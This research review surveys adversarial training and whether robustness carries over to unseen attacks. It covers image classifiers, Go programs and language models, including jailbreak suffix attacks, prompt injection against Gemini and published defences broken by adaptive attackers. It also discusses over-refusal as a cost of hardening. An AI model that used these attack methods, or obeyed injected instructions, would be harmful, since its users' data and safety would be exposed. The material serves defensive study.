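*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why one-step training fails. A network can lower its loss on one-step attacks either by becoming robust or by developing small, sharp bends in its loss around each training image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction. The second way provides only what Uesato and colleagues called obscurity, because the harmful images still exist.

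Tests by Tramèr and colleagues on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, fit this explanation. One-step training cut a network's error rate under the one-step attack from 69.6% to 26.6%, close to its 22.0% error on unaltered images. When they added a small random step before the gradient step, to get clear of the bends, the trained network's error rose to 64.8%. Attacks computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3% error, more than the one-step attack computed on the trained network itself. This is a good sign that the defence was hiding weaknesses instead of removing them.

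### When weak training attacks are enough

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that a defender does not have to train on strong attacks, at least for images. They trained CIFAR10 classifiers on several versions of the one-step attack and tested them all with a 50-step PGD attack restarted ten times.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under strong PGD |
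|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step from a random starting point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, but a step long enough to reach the limit every time | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

A random start and a suitable step length raised accuracy from zero to within five points of multi-step training, in under a fifth of the time. Wong and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the training images were more varied. A step from the original image moves each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. With a random start, the training images spread over the whole permitted range. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier trained with a random first step on handwritten digits, but reached only 18.0% accuracy under a 20-step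 attack. Wong and colleagues point out that the random start in that version was more restricted.

The failures in the table happen suddenly. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) follows one classifier through its training. Around the thirteenth pass through the data, its accuracy under PGD collapsed just as its accuracy under the one-step attack used in training jumped. Anyone measuring only the one-step attack would have thought the defence had improved. Early stopping works because the developer keeps testing the classifier on a few images with PGD and halts training when its accuracy drops. Even a defender who trains on weak attacks therefore needs a strong one for testing.

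Researchers later found several more ways to prevent the collapse but, according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), did not adequately explain why it happens. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain one-step training as a baseline to see how well other methods avoid the collapse.

### Training on other people's attacks

Tramèr and colleagues had a different remedy, closer to what an AI developer does with jailbreaks collected from the public. They trained a network partly on attacks computed against other networks, so the network in training could not affect their strength. They then attacked it with images prepared on networks not used in training. The worst of these attacks caused 27.0% error, compared with 34.5% for a network with ordinary one-step training and 44.4% for an undefended one. The method did not protect against an attacker who had the network's weights and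 used the random-step or multi-step attack.

They also give a bound on the error $R$ that a future attacker $A^*$ can cause. With $\hat R$ for the error on $N$ training attacks, it says roughly that

$$R(A^*)\le \hat R(A_{\text{train}})+\text{disc}(A_{\text{train}},A^*)+r_N,$$

where $r_N$ shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. The middle term, the *discrepancy*, measures how differently the old and new attacks affect the models that training could have produced. Collecting more attacks of the same sort shrinks $r_N$ and leaves the discrepancy where it was. A million hobbyist jailbreaks would give a good estimate of how a model fares against hobbyists, but they limit what an expert can do only if the expert's attacks affect models in a similar way.

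The winning defence in a public competition in 2017 did well on average but poorly in the worst case. It classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly on average, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% against some of the submitted attacks. Another entry, which randomly altered images before passing them to the network that Tramèr and colleagues had released, was at least 53.6% accurate against every attack.

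### From one kind of image change to another

All of these attackers stayed within the same per-pixel limit. Robustness carries over much less reliably to other kinds of change, as Dai and colleagues' results with bent images suggest. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network classified 89.3% of handwritten digits correctly under their strongest attack. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before attacking, accuracy fell to 65%, although rotation alone caused less than 5% error.

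Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested whether training a classifier against one kind of attack helps it resist others. They used five kinds of attack at various strengths, 32 attacks in all, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training against strong "elastic" attacks, which bend the image, made classifiers more resistant to elastic attacks but less resistant to every other kind.

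Their follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), trained 48 models and scored them on six kinds of attack meant to stand for ones the defender had not foreseen, such as artificial fog and snow. A score of 100 means that a model does as well as the best models trained on the attack in question. These are the results for training with the per-pixel limit:

| Largest pixel change in training | Score on the per-pixel attack | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks | Accuracy on unaltered images |
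|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 | 86.7% |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 83.9% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 | 79.8% |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 74.5% |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 70.8% |

At first, scores on the known attack and on unknown attacks rise together, and moderate training triples the score on unknown attacks. Beyond that, further hardening against the known attack reduces protection against unknown ones. Even the most heavily trained model still scores more than twice as high on unknown attacks as an undefended one, but a developer who measured only the known attack would have trained well past the best stopping point.

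The choice of training attack also mattered. Training on attacks that limit the overall size of the change (its $L_2$ norm) instead of the change to each pixel raised the unforeseen score to 50.7. Training on both kinds took twice the computing power and reached only 50.9. Some methods improved the score without using attacks. One that mixes simple random alterations into the training images raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary images. A later version of the benchmark, *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, has eighteen new attacks and reports more encouraging results, with a range of defence strategies helping to close the gap.

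Robustness can also transfer in only one direction. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) compared the per-pixel limit with a limit on the total change, which an attacker can concentrate on a few pixels. A CIFAR10 classifier trained on the per-pixel attack was 71.0% accurate against that attack but 16.4% accurate against the total-change attack. A classifier trained on the total-change attack was 66.2% accurate against that attack and 53.4% accurate against the per-pixel attack. A classifier trained on both was 61.1% accurate when the attacker could use whichever attack worked on each image, about five points below the 66.2% that the total-change classifier reached against its own attack.

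They prove that in a simple setting no classifier can withstand both attacks. Suppose each picture contains one strong clue to whether it shows a cat or a dog, and many faint clues. One attacker can shift every clue slightly, enough to reverse the faint ones, and the other can change a single clue a lot, enough to reverse the strong one. A cat altered by the first attacker then has a strong cat clue and faint dog clues, and so does a dog altered by the second. A classifier has to give these identical pictures the same answer, so its accuracy under the two attacks averages at most 50%, which is no better than guessing. The conflict is evidently less severe for real photographs, given the 61.1%.

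Attackers can also combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh trained another classifier on the per-pixel attack and on rotations and small shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one of the two, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. So training against two known attacks separately doesn't guarantee protection against their combination.

### Go programs

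In image studies, the defender usually trains once and the attacker then attacks without a further response, whereas experiments with the board game Go went through several rounds between the same two sides. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a second program trained to beat KataGo, which won over 97% of games. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect in time. It wins this way rather than by playing well in the ordinary sense.

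More computation did not remove the weakness. The adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. The attack also worked on other Go programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use it without a computer and beat several superhuman programs convincingly. Discovering the attack took machine training, but a person could then carry it out, so a strong attacker's discovery can also help weaker ones.

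KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training on such positions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports what happened when researchers trained the adversaries again:

- Against the hardened version of December 2023, a retrained ring-building adversary won 65% of games, with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move.
- In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from that adversary to the training data, along with positions from one that used a different trick, getting KataGo to "gift" it two stones. Against the resulting version of May 2024, yet another ring-building adversary won 56%, although KataGo was now using 65,536 visits.

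The rings in the last attack were larger and more oblong than the original ones, and the researchers suggest that training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. Part of the drop from 97% could also come from the extra search. Hardening made the attack less reliable, but at 56%, an attacker still needs fewer than two games on average to get a win. The attacker's main work is retraining the adversary. Attackers can build on earlier rounds just as defenders do, and the researchers made both new ring-building adversaries by adjusting an old one.

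Two rounds of hardening didn't remove KataGo's weakness, even though its developers knew exactly what it was, the rules of Go don't change, and a program can play as many practice games as its computing power allows. This is discouraging for the idea that defenders can eventually fix all of a model's weaknesses.

### Applying the results to language models

In the image experiments, training on a strong attack usually protected against weaker attacks of the same kind, while training on a weak attack often failed to protect against stronger ones. The exception Wong and colleagues found matters for early deployment because it suggests that training on weak attacks can be useful if they are varied enough. Millions of users with different aims might supply that variety, but not if most of them copy the same few jailbreaks from a forum.

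Variety is harder to define for a chatbot. With images, $\varepsilon$ defines every permitted attack, so a defender can sample the whole range and search it for an attack close to the worst case. Nobody can write down all the ways to disguise a harmful request. Text also comes in separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it smoothly along a gradient as with pixels. And a reworded request may no longer be harmful, whereas a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Developers therefore can't simply train on the strongest attack, because they have no comparable way to find it.

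In some ways, chatbots are easier to defend than image classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh's impossibility proof relies on two attacks that push the classifier towards opposite mistakes. Jailbreaks all push a chatbot towards the same mistake, helping when it should refuse, so a developer can always resist more of them by making the chatbot refuse more, though it will then also refuse more harmless requests. Image attackers also usually have the model's weights and unlimited tries, while someone attacking a commercial chatbot normally has neither and risks a ban.

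The image studies also report how often an attack succeeds when changes to the picture stay within a fixed limit. They don't test anything like a team spending six months attacking one model, so even their best results for transfer can't be used to estimate how much effort it would take to break a model.

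## Experiments on language models facing unseen attacks

Researchers can define the attacker in one kind of jailbreak, the *suffix attack*, almost as exactly as they do with images. A suffix attack adds a string of text, often gibberish, to the end of a harmful request and adjusts that string until the model complies. The string's length limits the attacker much as the largest pixel change does with images, and is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The best-known automated version, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradient to decide which tokens are worth changing.

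Longer suffixes work better, but they take much more computing power to find, so training on them is expensive. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked whether a developer could train on short suffixes instead. They proved a theorem about a very simple language model, with one layer and only linear attention, which sees some worked examples in its prompt and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker adds $M$ more examples and may shift each of them by a limited amount. If the model trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ shifted examples and then meets $M_{\text{test}}$ of them, the upper bound on its robust risk grows with

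$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}.$$

The length of the suffixes needed in training therefore grows only as $\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the length of the suffixes the model must later resist, so doubling the training length offsets a fourfold increase in attack length.

Experiments on five real open models fit this pattern. Training on 20-token GCG suffixes cut the success rate of suffixes up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every case. The defender thus gains protection against a stronger attacker with little effort. But both attackers use GCG, whereas most people who jailbreak chatbots write ordinary sentences. The stronger attacker only uses a longer suffix, much like one who takes twenty PGD steps against an image classifier trained on seven-step attacks.

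### Learning from a handful of jailbreaks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to what a company does after releasing a model. They took six jailbreak strategies already used on language models by people or programs, and showed the defender one successful example of each. Another AI model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, applying the same trick to other harmful topics. The defender used these to retrain a classifier that screens users' messages.

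The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks using the same six strategies more than 240-fold. Peng and colleagues also tested a variant of each strategy that the classifier had never seen. For example, one strategy hides a request in a code, and its variant used a different code. The variants' success rate fell more than 15-fold. The system refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

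More varied training helped a lot, as it did with Wong and colleagues' image classifiers. About 12% of all attacks, familiar strategies and variants combined, still worked when the defender trained on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% with all the imitations. The kind of defence mattered too. A filter that looked for telltale patterns of characters did nearly as well as the classifier on familiar strategies but much worse on the variants.

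Of these experiments, this one best supports early deployment. Hobbyists copy and modify each other's jailbreaks, and a defender who has seen one version can apparently block most of its variants. This may not hold for new strategies, since Peng and colleagues tested variants of known strategies, which they chose themselves. They warn that attackers who know how the defence works may design new attacks to get around it. They also assume that the developer finds out about a jailbreak after it succeeds, and say that this method alone may not be enough where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

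### Attacking the model from the inside

Developers can also try to avoid depending on particular jailbreaks. In *latent adversarial training*, the simulated attacker directly changes the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, instead of writing a prompt. It shifts them in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely, and developers then train the model to refuse anyway. They hope that jailbreaks with very different wording shift the activations in similar ways, so that learning to resist these shifts protects the model against all of them.

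In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3, an open model from Meta, against attacks on its internal activations, then tested it with several kinds of jailbreak not used in training. An attack that writes the start of the model's answer worked 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8% when the training also included the internal attacks. For PAIR, in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the request, the corresponding rates were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%. Ordinary refusal training therefore made the model somewhat easier to break with PAIR, while adding the internal attacks protected it against every jailbreak tested.

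Sheshadri and colleagues found the hardened model relatively difficult to jailbreak by hand, but they succeeded. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the remaining vulnerability to the narrow range of harmful behaviour that such training simulates, and reports that widening the range makes models considerably more robust.

### Hardening Gemini

Google adversarially trained Gemini, a commercial model, against *indirect prompt injection*. In these attacks, an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read for its user, such as an email, and the model follows them. In Google's tests, the attacker tried to make Gemini send them the user's private data. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an attacker could build a highly effective injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 for less than $10.

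Google generated thousands of successful injections and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them and carry on with the user's task. The training included attacks through email but not through calendar events. Google then ran three automated attacks from scratch against the new model, each searching for the most effective injection.

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
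|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
| One AI model writes, another criticises | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| An AI model explores a tree of rewordings | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

The attacks' success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average. It fell about as much on the calendar as on email, although the model had never trained on calendar attacks, so the protection carried over between tools. It was much less consistent across types of attack. Gibberish attacks almost stopped working, but the best plain-language attack on the calendar was almost as effective as before and needed only half as many queries as it had against Gemini 2.0.

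Google also tried 1,799 prompts containing injections it had built earlier against Gemini 2.0. Their success rate fell from 92% to 18%, but according to the report, Google would have overestimated the model's robustness if it had not also tested new attacks. A developer who hardens a model and then tests it only on old jailbreaks runs the same risk.

The comparison isn't a clean test of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model, which may have made it easier to attack in plain language, according to the report. A simpler defence did better in the hardest case. A warning placed after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, limited the best calendar attack to a 10.8% success rate on Gemini 2.0, and to 6.2% when Google combined it with the trained model. The drawback is that users sometimes want the model to share private information, for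 example with a travel agent.

### A model trained on one strong attack

The image experiments suggested training on the strongest attack available and updating it as the model learns. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, included R2D2, a model meant to apply this approach to jailbreaks. It was trained against GCG, an attack that took about 20 minutes to produce each suffix. To save time, the researchers continually improved a pool of 180 attacks during training, so the model was always trained on suffixes adapted to its latest version.

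GCG then succeeded against R2D2 only 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most robust models. The training also helped against every other attack in the benchmark, but less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which an AI model rewrites the request in ordinary language. *HarmBench* warns that it may not be enough to train against a few attacks "and hope for generalization".

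*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* confirmed that warning, reporting a 100% success rate against R2D2, as judged by GPT-4. The attackers combined a prompt template with a suffix found by random search. They looked for the style of template that worked best against each model, which for R2D2 was a prompt that teaches by example. The same approach, with the template sometimes adapted to the model, reached 100% on eleven other models.

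R2D2's training resembled PGD training for images, but jailbreaks don't have to stay within a fixed limit, so the attackers could switch to another kind of attack.

### People with half an hour

The attacks described so far were automated, and most sent a single message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers, who tried to get models to carry out 240 harmful tasks through an ordinary chat window. Each person had at most 30 minutes per task and could send as many messages as they liked. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started afresh. Reviewers checked the results.

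Red-teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3, including one with latent adversarial training. On the three open defences, they succeeded 20 to 65 percentage points more often than six automated attacks combined, even though two of those attacks used access to the model's internals. Automated attacks had a reported success rate of 0% against the fourth, a commercial defence called CYGNET, but the red-teamers broke it on 70.4% of tasks.

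Successful jailbreaks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. In the terms used here, the attackers were skilled but had a very small budget and no inside knowledge of the models. About 92% of their successes took more than one message, and the defenders may not have trained for long conversations. Li and colleagues caution against directly comparing people with programs, because the two worked under different rules and the people cost far more. Their result still undermines the use of automated tests to rank defences, because CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than a related open defence but was easier for people to break.

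Expertise mattered in a separate test of a model that researchers had altered to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to finish within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues lifted the limit and gave them 240 hours in total. They again did better than the automated attacks, but succeeded less often than on the other tasks. Experts who can recognize a correct answer might do better than these red-teamers, though hobbyists probably wouldn't.

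### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

The most thorough test of this kind is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. The originally reported attack success rates against most of these defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

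The defences work in four ways:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off text from outside sources, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to block harmful requests.
- Three train the model on attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection.
- Four put a separate detector around the model: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
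- Two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden test that an injection should cause it to fail. MELON runs the model a second time on a different task and checks whether it takes the same suspicious actions.

Nasr and colleagues describe attackers with three levels of access. Some can see the model's weights and internal activity, others can see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and the rest see only the finished answer. The attacks use four methods: following the model's gradient, training an attacking model by trial and error (reinforcement learning), having an AI model evolve a population of prompts ("search"), and having people write attacks. All four involve repeatedly proposing attacks, testing them and improving the best ones. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. The gradient method was the least reliable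 of the four, and they used it only on the defence RPO.

The three trained defences are the most direct evidence of what happens to a model hardened against known attacks. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tried against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Attacks on MetaSecAlign had a reported success rate of 2% with a fixed set of injections, but attacks found by search succeeded 96% of the time.

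They also recorded how many queries search needed against the defences they tested on a shared set of prompt-injection tasks. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, plus one column for GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Search succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
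| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

PIGuard held up best on Gemini. It stopped the fixed attack completely and stopped search 29% of the time, and when search succeeded, it needed more than three times as many queries. But PIGuard blocked so much harmless activity that the model completed barely half as many ordinary tasks. MELON did fairly well against an attacker who didn't know about it. With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON, rising to 95% when the attacker knew about the defense.

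The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted search attacks about as well as Gemini protected by PIGuard, and it completed far more ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

The experiments left out systems that defend against attacks by planning all their actions before reading any untrusted text. Hidden instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so most of the attacks would certainly have failed. These systems suit only some tasks, since an assistant often has to read an email before it can plan its actions. They also don't protect against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user who gives the instructions.

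### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with 40 prompt-injection challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections, watched what the model did and tried again, without being told whether a defence was in place. Together, they beat every challenge. Search had attempted 29 of the same challenges and succeeded on 69% of them.

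But most individual attempts failed. In one challenge with GPT-5 Mini and Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked, depending on how long the model reasoned. Among the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best reached 75% and the other two did worse than search.

A large group can therefore break a system even if nearly all of its members fail. This supports half of the case for early deployment, that a million users will find weaknesses a small testing team would miss. But the prizes came to only $500 per challenge, so most criminal groups could afford the same help, though they would have trouble advertising for it.

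### What unlimited effort proves

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, and state that they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. This is normal in computer security, where a lock that opens after a day of guessing counts as bad. A successful attack under this assumption proves that the defence has a hole, but a failed one proves very little, since a better attack may turn up.

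The defences are still useful. A casual attacker with ten minutes might never find the weaknesses, and Nasr and colleagues themselves say that detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. The researchers' search attack also had advantages that an outsider may lack. It could see how strongly the detector flagged each attempt, and it could keep trying without being banned.

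In practice, search used at most 800 queries per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, so the results give a rough idea of how much effort it takes to break a model. MetaSecAlign is a hardened version of Llama 3.3, which allows a direct comparison. The hardening cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%. It cut search's success rate only from 100% to 96% and raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, still few enough for anyone who can write a script to send. Robustness did transfer to the stronger attacker, but the hardening cut the fixed attack's success rate sevenfold while it less than tripled the queries search needed.

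Two features of the study limit what it can show about hardening by early deployment. First, ten of the 12 defences concern prompt injection, and only RPO and Circuit Breakers faced jailbreaks. Both failed at least 96% of the time, but neither is a complete set of commercial safeguards, such as one that includes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Second, the study ends after the attacker responds to the defence, whereas a company can respond in turn to the attacks it sees, as Peng and colleagues propose. In the Go experiments, the defender did get further turns, but newly trained adversaries still won more than half their games.

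### Fifteen tries instead of one

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much adapting helps an attacker by having AI models attack each other. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models in 21 scenarios, such as extracting a password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could study its earlier failures. The defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones, as a chatbot does in a new conversation.

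In the first round, the attacks worked 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, they had worked 7.9% of the time against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. Extra tries alone don't explain the increase, because in three scenarios, attackers who remembered their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of tries but no memory won none.

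Jain and colleagues then replayed successful attacks, which worked again on the same model 67% of the time but on a different model only 12% of the time. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. So a developer who collects attacks on a weak system may learn little about a stronger one. Poor transfer also helps defenders by making jailbreaks harder to reuse.

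Adding a paragraph that told the defender to trust its original task over later text that contradicts it had a similarly uneven effect. In two scenarios where the attacker forged an authority, the attacker's successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In the password scenario, they stayed at 18 in 45. The repair generalised to a second attack that relied on the same weakness but did not help against a different one.

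### Counting the attacker's computing power

Number of tries is a poor measure of cost when one try can take a thousand times as much computing as another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count arithmetic operations instead. Suppose an attacker makes up to $\lambda$ tries at each harmful request. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of requests that succeed and $\bar C(\lambda)$ the average computation spent per request. The cost of reaching a success rate $\tau$ is then

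$$C_{@\tau}=\min_\lambda\left\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge\tau\right\}.$$

This is close to the cost to break, but measured in computation instead of money. The paper argues that defenders should try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than seek perfect robustness. The table shows how much computation, in trillions of operations, attacks needed to reach 50% success on some small open models.

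| Model | Ready-made templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| The same, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

The extra safety training increased the resources needed for PAIR by 43% and for ready-made templates by 16%. It reduced them for GCG, which reached 50% success on the model with the extra training but never on the original. A developer who tested only with PAIR would have missed this. However, GCG's failure to reach 50% on the original model isn't strong evidence of safety, because the attacker had only ten tries and a normal GCG run takes hundreds of steps.

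Breaking the bigger Qwen2.5 model with GCG takes 20 times as much compute as breaking the smaller one, but the bigger model has 14 times as many weights, and the compute for each GCG step grows roughly in proportion. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a larger model, and comparatively little from its resistance. The templates don't need GCG's calculations, and the compute they require rose less than threefold. All these attacks take very little compute. Running GCG against 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics chip, or a few minutes per request at most.

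### Wording and intent

Suppose a model is trained to refuse a thousand jailbreaks that all present the request as part of a story. It can refuse every one by detecting the harmful request or by treating any story as suspicious. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so only testing the model on a new attack can show which it learned. Gemini appears to have learned a mixture of general and narrow rules. Training on email attacks helped it resist calendar attacks, so it had learned something more general than a list of forbidden emails. But it failed against new plain-language attacks much more often than against old ones, which means that much of its resistance depended on the wording of the old attacks.

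*Jailbroken* (2023) gives a reason why safety training may fail against unseen attacks, which it calls *mismatched generalisation*. A language model learns its general abilities from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it can understand requests in forms that its safety training never covered. For example, it may have learned to read an unusual code from text on the internet without being trained to refuse requests written in that code. Collecting jailbreaks from the public widens the safety training, but only to the forms that people have tried.

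*Jailbroken* adds a second reason, *competing objectives*. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and they penalise it for refusing harmless requests. An attacker can word a harmful request so that refusing it looks like disobeying a harmless instruction. Training on more examples may change which requests the model refuses, but it doesn't remove the conflict between the two aims.

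If safety training teaches a model to resist individual tricks rather than what they have in common, combined tricks should succeed even when the model resists each one separately. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses combined tricks to test for this mismatched generalisation and reports evidence of it. Tramèr and Boneh's image classifier had the same weakness when attackers combined rotations with pixel changes.

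Learning to recognise harmful intent would help a great deal, but sometimes an attack's text doesn't reveal it. One tactic in Li and colleagues' study spreads a harmful request over a series of messages that each look innocent. Many of the injections that got past the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' study read like routine office instructions, and a detector strict enough to stop them would also stop real ones.

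A defender may do better by looking at more than one message, because it can notice repeated attempts even if it hasn't seen the particular jailbreak before. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember earlier rounds, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of contests instead of 57.4%. The rate fell to 14.8% when they also gave the attacker instructions suited to a continuing conversation. These figures come from one attacking model and three scenarios, and an attacker can often avoid being remembered by opening a new account.

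## Experiments with more capable models and attackers

A developer can reuse its collected attacks, classifiers and experience with a new model, but has to train the model to refuse all over again. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also tests 13 jailbreak methods and five defences, makes the same distinction between filters, which a developer can move to another model, and safety training, which it has to repeat for each model.

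A defence that can be applied to any model may protect some models much better than others. Xu and colleagues added a reminder of the safety rules to the instructions of two small open models. Against an attack that rewrites requests to be more persuasive, the reminder cut the success rate by 94% on Llama 3 and by 1% on Mistral. They think the reminder helped Mistral less because its safety training was weaker.

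Classifiers can also fall behind the model they guard. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describes how an attacker and a capable model may converse in a language or code that a weaker classifier can't read. The classifier then lets more through, although nobody has changed it. A developer can train a better classifier on the old examples, so the examples are likely to remain useful longer than any particular classifier.

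Old attacks can also help produce new ones. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, trained an automated attacker called Shade partly on techniques from those contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using Shade to test a new model before release, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. This is a harder test than replaying stored prompts.

### Larger models with the same training

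In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether adversarial training works better on more capable models. They used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. They turned most of the models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, because even tiny models do well at several of these. An attack succeeded if adding a string of text turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

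Before adversarial training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. The suffix attack GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. But when classifying spam, one Pythia model was easier to fool than another one-fiftieth its size. Size made no clear difference in a task about word lengths.

Howe and colleagues then put the models through rounds of adversarial training, with 200 new attacks in each. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computing power in total, because each round used more.

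How well the robustness carried over depended on how the new attack differed from the one used in training:

- Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack.
- Training on random text gave small models some protection against GCG, whose success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%. Large models gained less.
- When GCG inserted its text near the end of the prompt instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less.
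- When GCG put its text at the start of the prompt, no model had much protection, whatever its size.

The second result weakens the case for early deployment, because when models were trained on a weak attack and tested against a strong one, the more capable models benefited least. Howe and colleagues suspect that training on simple attacks was enough to help the small models, which were very vulnerable, while the large ones needed training on more sophisticated attacks. The third result is more encouraging because it suggests that capable models learn something broader from each attack.

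However, each model in these experiments trained on attacks against itself. The results show how much models of different sizes learn from hardening, but not how much a large model would gain from attacks a developer collected on a small one.

Howe and colleagues also compared the two sides' spending. Suppose a developer uses an amount of computing $D$ on adversarial training, and the attacker needs an amount $A$ to keep succeeding 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, they found roughly

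$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1.$$

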